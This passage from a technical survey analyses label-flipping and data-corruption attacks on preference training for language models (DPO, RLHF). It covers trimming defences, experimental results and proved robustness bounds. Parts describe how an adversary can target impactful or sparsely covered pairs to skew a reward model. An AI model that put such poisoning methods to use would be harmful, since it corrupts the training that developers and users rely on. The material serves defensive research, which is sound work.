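| HH-RLHF | 5% | 0.015 | 0.039 | 0.015 | 0.039 |
| | 10% | 0.034 | 0.048 | 0.038 | 0.048 |
| | 30% | 0.120 | 0.072 | 0.150 | 0.071 |
| UltraFeedback | 5% | 0.010 | 0.023 | 0.013 | 0.024 |
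| | 10% | 0.024 | 0.027 | 0.030 | 0.027 |
| | 30% | 0.071 | 0.032 | 0.077 | 0.030 |

With 5% of labels flipped, the regularised defences at least roughly doubled the divergence. They were clearly better than plain DPO only at 20% and above. The penalty had the same strength at every attack size, and a weaker one might have done less damage at 5%. Still, this evidence gives a developer who expects an adversary to control a few per cent of the labels little reason to adopt these defences. Even at 30%, trimming improved on regularised DPO by no more than 0.004.

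A developer also has to guess *K*. If the guess is too low, the theorem no longer applies, and if it is too high, the method throws away more correct labels. With *K* = 48,000 and no attack, the divergence was 0.018 for Trim-K and 0.007 for Soft-Trim-K.

In a further test, the adversary always flipped 20% of the labels, while the assumed share of flipped labels varied from 0% to 32%. Without regularisation, Trim-K did worst on all three datasets at 32%, the only nonzero setting that satisfied the theorem. On HH-RLHF, for example, its divergence rose from 0.082 at 0% to 0.110 at 32%. With regularisation, the assumed share hardly mattered, and the divergence stayed between 0.063 and 0.064.

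The researchers then chose *K* by comparing each defended policy with the clean one on 500 held-out pairs. They found the best setting this way in 31 of 36 cases, but only 15 of the chosen values were at least as large as the true number of flips. The value of *K* that works best is therefore often too small for the guarantee to hold. A real developer also wouldn't have a clean policy to compare with. Wu reports statistical tests that can detect random swaps of 10% of the labels, but these tests need either a reference known to be clean or several separately trained models. A developer who detects corruption still doesn't know how many labels an adversary has flipped.

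### Policies that learn their own features

The constant shift requires fixed features. In a neural network, a flip changes the gradient by

$$\beta\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big],$$

which depends on the current weights. A pair that looks harmless at the start can have a high impact later, so no ranking made before training is final. The loss is also no longer convex, and the argument that limits the movement of the weights doesn't carry over.

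Yang, Xu and Lai also tested a small network with eight hidden units on top of 32 frozen features. They ranked the pairs by impact once, before training, and flipped 30% of 6,000 labels in a targeted attack. Averaged over three runs, the divergence was 0.213 for DPO and 0.297 for Trim-K. With regularisation, it was 0.141 for DPO and 0.115 for Trim-K, a reduction of 18.7% and about twice the relative gain in the linear experiment. Recalculating the impacts every 500 steps lowered the divergence for regularised Trim-K to 0.106. When the attack flipped 5% of the labels, all the regularised methods again did worse than plain DPO.

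This network has 272 trainable parameters, so the result is weak evidence about a language model with billions. Calculating the impacts would be feasible for a larger model if training adjusts only small add-on matrices. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (Fein and Aranguiz-Dias, 2025) did a similar calculation for a reward model with about a billion parameters, training only 0.12% of them. The method estimates the direction of each pair's effect as well as its size. It multiplies the pair's gradient by the inverse of the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, as in the leaderboard study, and checks whether training on that pair would raise the loss on 100 validation pairs.

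Removing the most harmful 10% of about 8,500 pairs raised accuracy by 1.5%, which isn't statistically significant on 1,000 test pairs. A simpler version that ignored the second derivatives found harmful pairs about as well as random deletion did. Nobody had attacked these data, so the test doesn't show how well the method would work against an adversary. Knowing the direction of each pair's influence should help against targeted flips, where Trim-K deleted more correct labels than flipped ones. But finding the direction requires validation labels that the adversary can't reach.

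## Proved limits on the corrupted fraction

Any method that uses only the corrupted labels has a limit that more data can't remove. Suppose annotators prefer response A to B with probability *p*, and a fraction ε of the labels on that comparison is arbitrary. A's observed share can then be anywhere from (1 − ε)*p*, if all the arbitrary labels favour B, to (1 − ε)*p* + ε, if they all favour A.

With *p* = 0.7 and ε = 0.1, the observed share lies between 0.63 and 0.73. The Bradley–Terry model converts these two limits into reward differences of 0.53 and 0.99, while the true difference is 0.85. Another million labels with the same corruption would make the estimate of the observed share more precise, but wouldn't reveal how far that share is from *p*.

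A developer has to infer the true preference from the observed share. At ε = 0.1, an observed share of 0.7 is consistent with any true preference from 0.67 to 0.78, which corresponds to a reward difference from 0.69 to 1.25. An observed share of 0.95 is consistent even with a unanimous true preference, so the labels put no upper limit on the reward difference.

These ranges assume that arbitrary labels replace honest ones regardless of whether the honest labels favour A or B. An adversary who reads the labels first can replace only those that favour A, or only those that favour B. The observed share can then be anywhere from *p* − ε to *p* + ε, which gives the flip threshold of *p* − 1/2 found for rankings.

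### Why the ceiling is one half

Two true preferences *p* and *p*′ can produce exactly the same observed share whenever

$$|p-p'|\le\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

Suppose a fraction ε of the labels is corrupted, and the true preference for A is either *p* or *p*′. The honest labels make the observed shares for A differ by (1 − ε)|*p* − *p*′|, and arbitrary labels can offset a difference of at most ε. The two preferences can therefore be indistinguishable when they are no more than ε/(1 − ε) apart. This limit is about 0.11 at ε = 0.1. At ε = 0.286 it is about 0.4, enough to confuse a preference of 0.7 with one of 0.3. At ε = 0.5 it is 1, so a unanimous preference for A can look like a unanimous preference for B.

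The same argument works for any kind of data. Suppose an adversary controls half the data and fills that half with what a different hypothesis would have produced. If that other hypothesis were true, the adversary could fill half with data the first would have produced. Both cases produce the same mixture, so every algorithm gives the same answer in both and is wrong in at least one.

Registration can tolerate more than half of its matches being false because the false matches are scattered and don't fit the same wrong transformation. Random label flips at a known rate are another exception to the one-half limit. If a developer knows that 80% of the labels are flipped, reversing them all leaves 20% wrong.

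The ceiling applies to each comparison separately, so an adversary can reach it with a very small share of the whole dataset. Zhang, Chen and colleagues proved this for learning from numerical rewards in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Suppose a dataset contains ratings of 100 possible answers to one prompt. At least one answer has no more than 1% of the ratings, so an adversary who controls 1% of the data can replace every rating of that answer.

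With *d* separate answers, the adversary can raise one answer's average rating by about *d*ε. Suppose another answer is truly better than that one by half that amount. The learner can't tell whether the first answer is truly the best or has false ratings, so it loses at least *d*ε/2 in one of the two cases. Inflating one answer is enough to cause this loss because training selects for the highest score.

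Zhang and colleagues show that this loss is unavoidable even if the learner decides in advance how often to rate each answer. They conclude that robustness is impossible in the worst case once *d* reaches 1/ε. For 4,096 features, that is a corrupted fraction of 0.024%, or 39 labels in 160,000. But the worst case requires features as separate as those of 100 unrelated answers. When responses share features, correct labels on one response also help score the others.

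*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2023) proves a lower bound of the same form for learners that know the total amount of corruption. Its algorithm nearly matches the bound, so a loss proportional to *d*ε is roughly the best possible guarantee for linear problems.

### From corrupted rewards to corrupted preferences

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) extended such guarantees to preference labels. "Offline" means the learner has a fixed dataset and can't try out new behaviour. Each example is a pair of trajectories, both sequences of *H* steps, with a label for the better one. A language model's whole response can count as a single step. An attacker inspects the data and then arbitrarily changes the labels, features or both in up to a fraction ε of the pairs.

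Mandal and colleagues assume that rewards are linear in *d* known features. They reduce the problem to learning from corrupted rewards, which researchers already knew how to do:

1. Split the pairs at random into two halves.
2. Fit the reward weights to the first half by trimmed maximum likelihood, leaving out the fraction ε that fits worst.
3. If the data don't determine the weights well, keep every set of weights that fits nearly as well as the best one.
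4. Use a robust offline method to learn a policy from the second half. If several sets of weights remain, judge each policy by the least favourable set.

The guarantee depends on *coverage*, which is how much the feature differences vary in each direction. If only 1% of pairs differ in whether a response cites its sources, an attacker who controls 1% of the data can decide how the reward model scores citations.

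*Uniform coverage* means that the average squared feature difference is at least ξ in every direction. The loss in reward is then close to proportional to ε/ξ, and the theorem requires ξ to be at least 5ε. If no response's feature vector is longer than 1, the squared differences add up to at most 4 across all *d* directions, so ξ can't exceed 4/*d*. The theorem therefore covers corrupted fractions of at most 0.8/*d*. That is 0.2% for 384 features and 0.02% for 4,096 features, or 31 labels in 160,000 in the latter case. Training may still succeed above that fraction, but Zhang and colleagues' lower bound suggests that a limit of order 1/*d* isn't due only to a weakness in the proof.

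The weaker condition of a *low relative condition number* requires coverage only in the directions where the target policy differs from a reference policy. For example, a developer who wants better answers to coding questions wouldn't need comparisons of poems. This leaves some reward weights undetermined, so the algorithm has to search among them. At each step, the robust offline method returns only an estimate of how good the best policy is, with an error of about √ε. Estimating slopes from these inexact values increases the error to roughly its square root, so the final loss is proportional to ε^(1/4).

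A method that also returns the slopes reduces this to √ε, but it needs a further coverage condition. The table lists these rates without constant factors, along with a logarithmic rate for trimming.

| Corrupted fraction ε | ε log(1/ε) | Close to ε (uniform coverage) | √ε | ε^(1/4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.23 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.56 |
| 1% | 0.046 | 0.086 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 0.1% | 0.0069 | 0.014 | 0.032 | 0.18 |
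| 0.01% | 0.0009 | 0.0021 | 0.010 | 0.10 |

At the ε^(1/4) rate, reducing corruption from 1% to 0.01% lowers the error only from 0.32 to 0.10. The rate described as close to ε is ε multiplied by exp(√log(1/ε)), which is only slightly better than √ε at 1% corruption and worse at 10%.

The constants are large too. With 384 features and a relative condition number of 1, one term of the ε^(1/4) bound is at least 154 at 1% corruption. The rewards of two responses can differ by at most about 39, so the bound is uninformative here. The theorem also requires about *d*⁵/ε³ preference pairs, or 8 × 10¹⁸ in this case.

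*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) extends the approach to several agents. As in the single-agent proof, rewards are bounded, so one corrupted pair can change the log-likelihood by only a limited amount, which keeps the corruption term finite.

### Better rates when only the labels are wrong

When corruption only flips labels, a simpler method works and the rate is better. Zhou, Wu and Orabona proved in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* that ordinary maximum likelihood is enough, provided the features and weights are bounded.

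Start at the true weights and corrupt a fraction ε of the labels. Each changed label shifts its own gradient by at most the length of its feature difference, which is at most 1 here, so the average gradient shifts by at most ε. The curvature of the loss resists this shift. With unlimited data, the fitted weights $\hat w$ and the true weights *w* satisfy

$$\lVert\hat w-w\rVert\le\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma\,\xi},\qquad \gamma=\frac{1}{2+e^{B}+e^{-B}},$$

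where *B* is the largest margin the model can produce. The bound for Trim-K, which Yang, Xu and Lai proved, likewise divides a gradient error by a curvature.

The factor 1/γ appears because the logistic function is flat at large margins. Raising a preference probability from 0.50 to 0.51 changes the reward difference by 0.04, but raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 changes it by 0.70. The same fraction of false labels can therefore distort strong preferences much more than weak ones. The factor is 4 when all margins are near zero and 150 when they can reach 5.

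Zhou and colleagues also found that the original proof by Mandal and colleagues left out this factor. The proof reversed an inequality and so treated 1/4, the largest possible curvature of the logistic loss, as the smallest. Mandal and colleagues' revised theorem includes a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the features.

The label-only bound is still very conservative. With 384 features, perfectly even coverage (ξ = 1/384) and true weights of length 5, it guarantees an error smaller than that length only if ε is below 0.009%, or about 14 labels in 160,000. In experiments, models tolerated thousands of times as many random flips. This is partly because random flips don't all push in the same direction, and partly because the bound uses the lowest curvature that any pair could have for every pair.

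If the data cover only the directions that matter for the target policy, the upper bound on the loss in reward is proportional to √ε/γ, an improvement on ε^(1/4). The known lower bound is only of order ε, so a better method might exist. Under uniform coverage, the upper and lower bounds are both proportional to ε.

These results also cover datasets with both random flips and an adversary, where the order of the two matters. Suppose each label is flipped with known probability η, perhaps to protect annotators' privacy, and the developer uses rDPO's correction. If the adversary acts after the random flips, the correction multiplies the adversary's effect by 1/(1 − 2η), which is about 4 when 38% of labels are flipped. If the adversary acts first, the random flips weaken the effect of false and honest labels alike, and the correction only restores both to their original strength.

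Zhou and colleagues tested this with GPT-2 Large on 1,697 synthetic preference pairs about money. With 38% random flips and 10% corruption, rDPO's win rate was 64.4% when the corruption came first and 58.6% when the random flips came first. But putting the flips first also left more labels wrong (44% compared with 40%), which could explain much of the difference.

*Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO* (2025) measures corruption by the total size of the label noise. Its bounds contain that total divided by the number of pairs, so, like R3M's guarantee, they go to zero only if the corruption grows more slowly than the dataset.

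### What trimming can guarantee

Trimming the examples that a model fits worst has a guarantee when the corrupted fraction is small. *Trimmed Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Robust Learning in Generalized Linear Models* (Awasthi, Kong and colleagues, 2022) studies the repeated trimming and refitting that Mandal and colleagues use for their reward weights. Generalised linear models include least squares, logistic regression and regression on counts.

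When a fraction ε of the labels is corrupted, the error in the weights of a logistic regression is at most a constant times ε log(1/ε). For numerical ratings, where the noise in honest ratings has standard deviation σ, the error is at most a constant times σε log(1/ε), and no method can do better than order σε. Earlier bounds for trimmed least squares were weaker. Some were proportional to σ alone, so they did not improve as ε fell, and another was proportional to σ√ε.

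These results seem to conflict with Čížek's proof that trimming by fit misses the true weights even on clean data. But Čížek kept the trimmed share fixed, and the error it causes shrinks as the share does. Awasthi and colleagues' proof uses two facts to control this error:

- Deleting any small share of well-behaved honest data changes the relevant averages only slightly. Mistakenly trimming some dissenting labels therefore does limited damage.
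- A false label survives trimming only if it fits at least as well as the honest labels that the procedure dropped. The surviving false labels therefore can't be extremely implausible.

The guarantee holds wherever the procedure stops, even if that isn't the global minimum of the trimmed loss, whereas the breakdown theorems for redescending losses apply only to the global minimum.

Groups of votes help here too. If each observation records *m* votes, the error is at most a constant times

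$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{\log(m/\varepsilon)\,\log(1/\varepsilon)}{m}} .$$

At 1% corruption, the expression equals 0.046 for single votes and 0.0065 for groups of 100, even though the adversary can change every vote in a corrupted group.

There is little theoretical reason to trim single preference labels. Ordinary maximum likelihood already has an error of order ε, without the logarithm, although Zhou and colleagues make somewhat different assumptions about the features. Trimming matters more for numerical scores, which can be wrong by any amount.

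When the attacker can also change the inputs, a low likelihood no longer reliably identifies the corrupted points. Awasthi and colleagues therefore remove observations with abnormal inputs before trimming. The error rates stay the same, but the developer has to know the covariance of the honest inputs, which describes how their features vary together.

### False labels during online training

In online training, the model's current behaviour determines which comparisons annotators see next. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) proves that ordinary regularised least squares can do very badly in this setting. Let ω be the total corruption over *K* comparisons. In the worst case, the total loss in reward is at least about

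$$\min(\omega\sqrt K,\;K),$$

ignoring constants and logarithms. For 10,000 comparisons, a total of 100, or 1% per comparison on average, is enough to make the loss proportional to *K*, so the average loss no longer shrinks. For a million comparisons, 0.1% is enough. One reason is that early false labels can steer the method away from the comparisons that would correct them.

The usual remedy gives less weight to comparisons in directions with few data, like the weighting of leverage points in logistic regression. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, analysed such a method for at most *C* flipped labels in *K* rounds. The flips add a total loss proportional to *dC*, so the average added loss is proportional to *d* times the corrupted fraction, *C*/*K*. They optimise the average over the worst outcomes, which makes the method more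 sensitive to flips. If only the worst tenth counts, the added loss is ten times as large. In their experiments, weighting reduced the total loss under all four attacks tested.

### The bounds side by side

The next table leaves out constants and the error from having limited data, and treats each response as a single step.

| Source | Corruption | Main assumptions | Tolerated fraction | Error or loss |
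|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any algorithm, one comparison | Labels | No other information | Below 1/2 | True preference lies in a range up to ε/(1 − ε) wide |
| Zhang and colleagues, any algorithm | Ratings | *d* separate answers | Below about 1/*d* | At least *d*ε |
| Mandal and colleagues | Labels and inputs | Linear reward, uniform coverage | ξ/5 | Close to ε/ξ |
| Mandal and colleagues | Labels and inputs | Linear reward, coverage of the target policy | No explicit limit | ε^(1/4) |
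| Zhou and colleagues | Labels | Linear reward, uniform coverage | Below 1/2 | ε/(γξ) |
| Zhou and colleagues | Labels | Linear reward, coverage of the target policy | Below 1/2 | √ε/γ |
| Awasthi and colleagues | Labels | Well-behaved inputs, bounded weights | A small constant | ε log(1/ε) |
| Awasthi and colleagues | Labels and inputs | As above, with known covariance | A small constant | ε log(1/ε) |
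| Ni and Lai | Flips during online training | Linear reward, weighted fit | No explicit limit | *d*ε per round |

A theorem that tolerates any corrupted fraction below 1/2 holds for all those fractions, but the error it allows can be too large to be useful even when the fraction is much lower, as in the example with 14 labels.

### Which assumptions fail for neural reward models

All the table's upper bounds for preference training assume fixed features. This is reasonable for a linear head on a frozen language model, but training the whole network changes the features. Mandal and colleagues list non-linear reward functions as an open problem, because their proofs rely on convexity. They tested their methods only in a simulated grid world.

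Uniform coverage fails when a model has more parameters than training pairs. Near any set of weights, 160,000 pairs can constrain at most 160,000 directions, while a large model has billions. In the remaining directions ξ is zero, so a bound that divides by ξ is infinite. Coverage can be poor even when only a head is trained on frozen features, because some features rarely differ between the two responses in a pair.

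Awasthi and colleagues' bound has no factor of *d* because they assume that extreme feature values are very rare in every direction. A feature that is zero for nearly all pairs but large for a few questions about drug interactions would violate this assumption. An adversary could concentrate the corruption on those pairs, as in Zhang and colleagues' example.

Trimming also relies on the fitted model assigning a low likelihood to false labels. A network that has memorised its training data assigns them a high likelihood, so trimming cannot identify them.

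Many of the methods also need to know the corrupted fraction, ε. Zhang and colleagues prove that without good coverage, no offline method can adapt to an unknown ε. A developer therefore has to guess an upper limit on ε, as with the *K* in Trim-K.

The lower bounds also apply to neural networks, because a network flexible enough to score each response separately includes the simple cases that the proofs use. Trusted labels, which the adversary can't corrupt, are a way around these bounds. About 900 of them would estimate a preference of 0.7 to within 3 percentage points. With 10% corruption, no number of ordinary labels could narrow the estimate to less than the range from 0.67 to 0.78.
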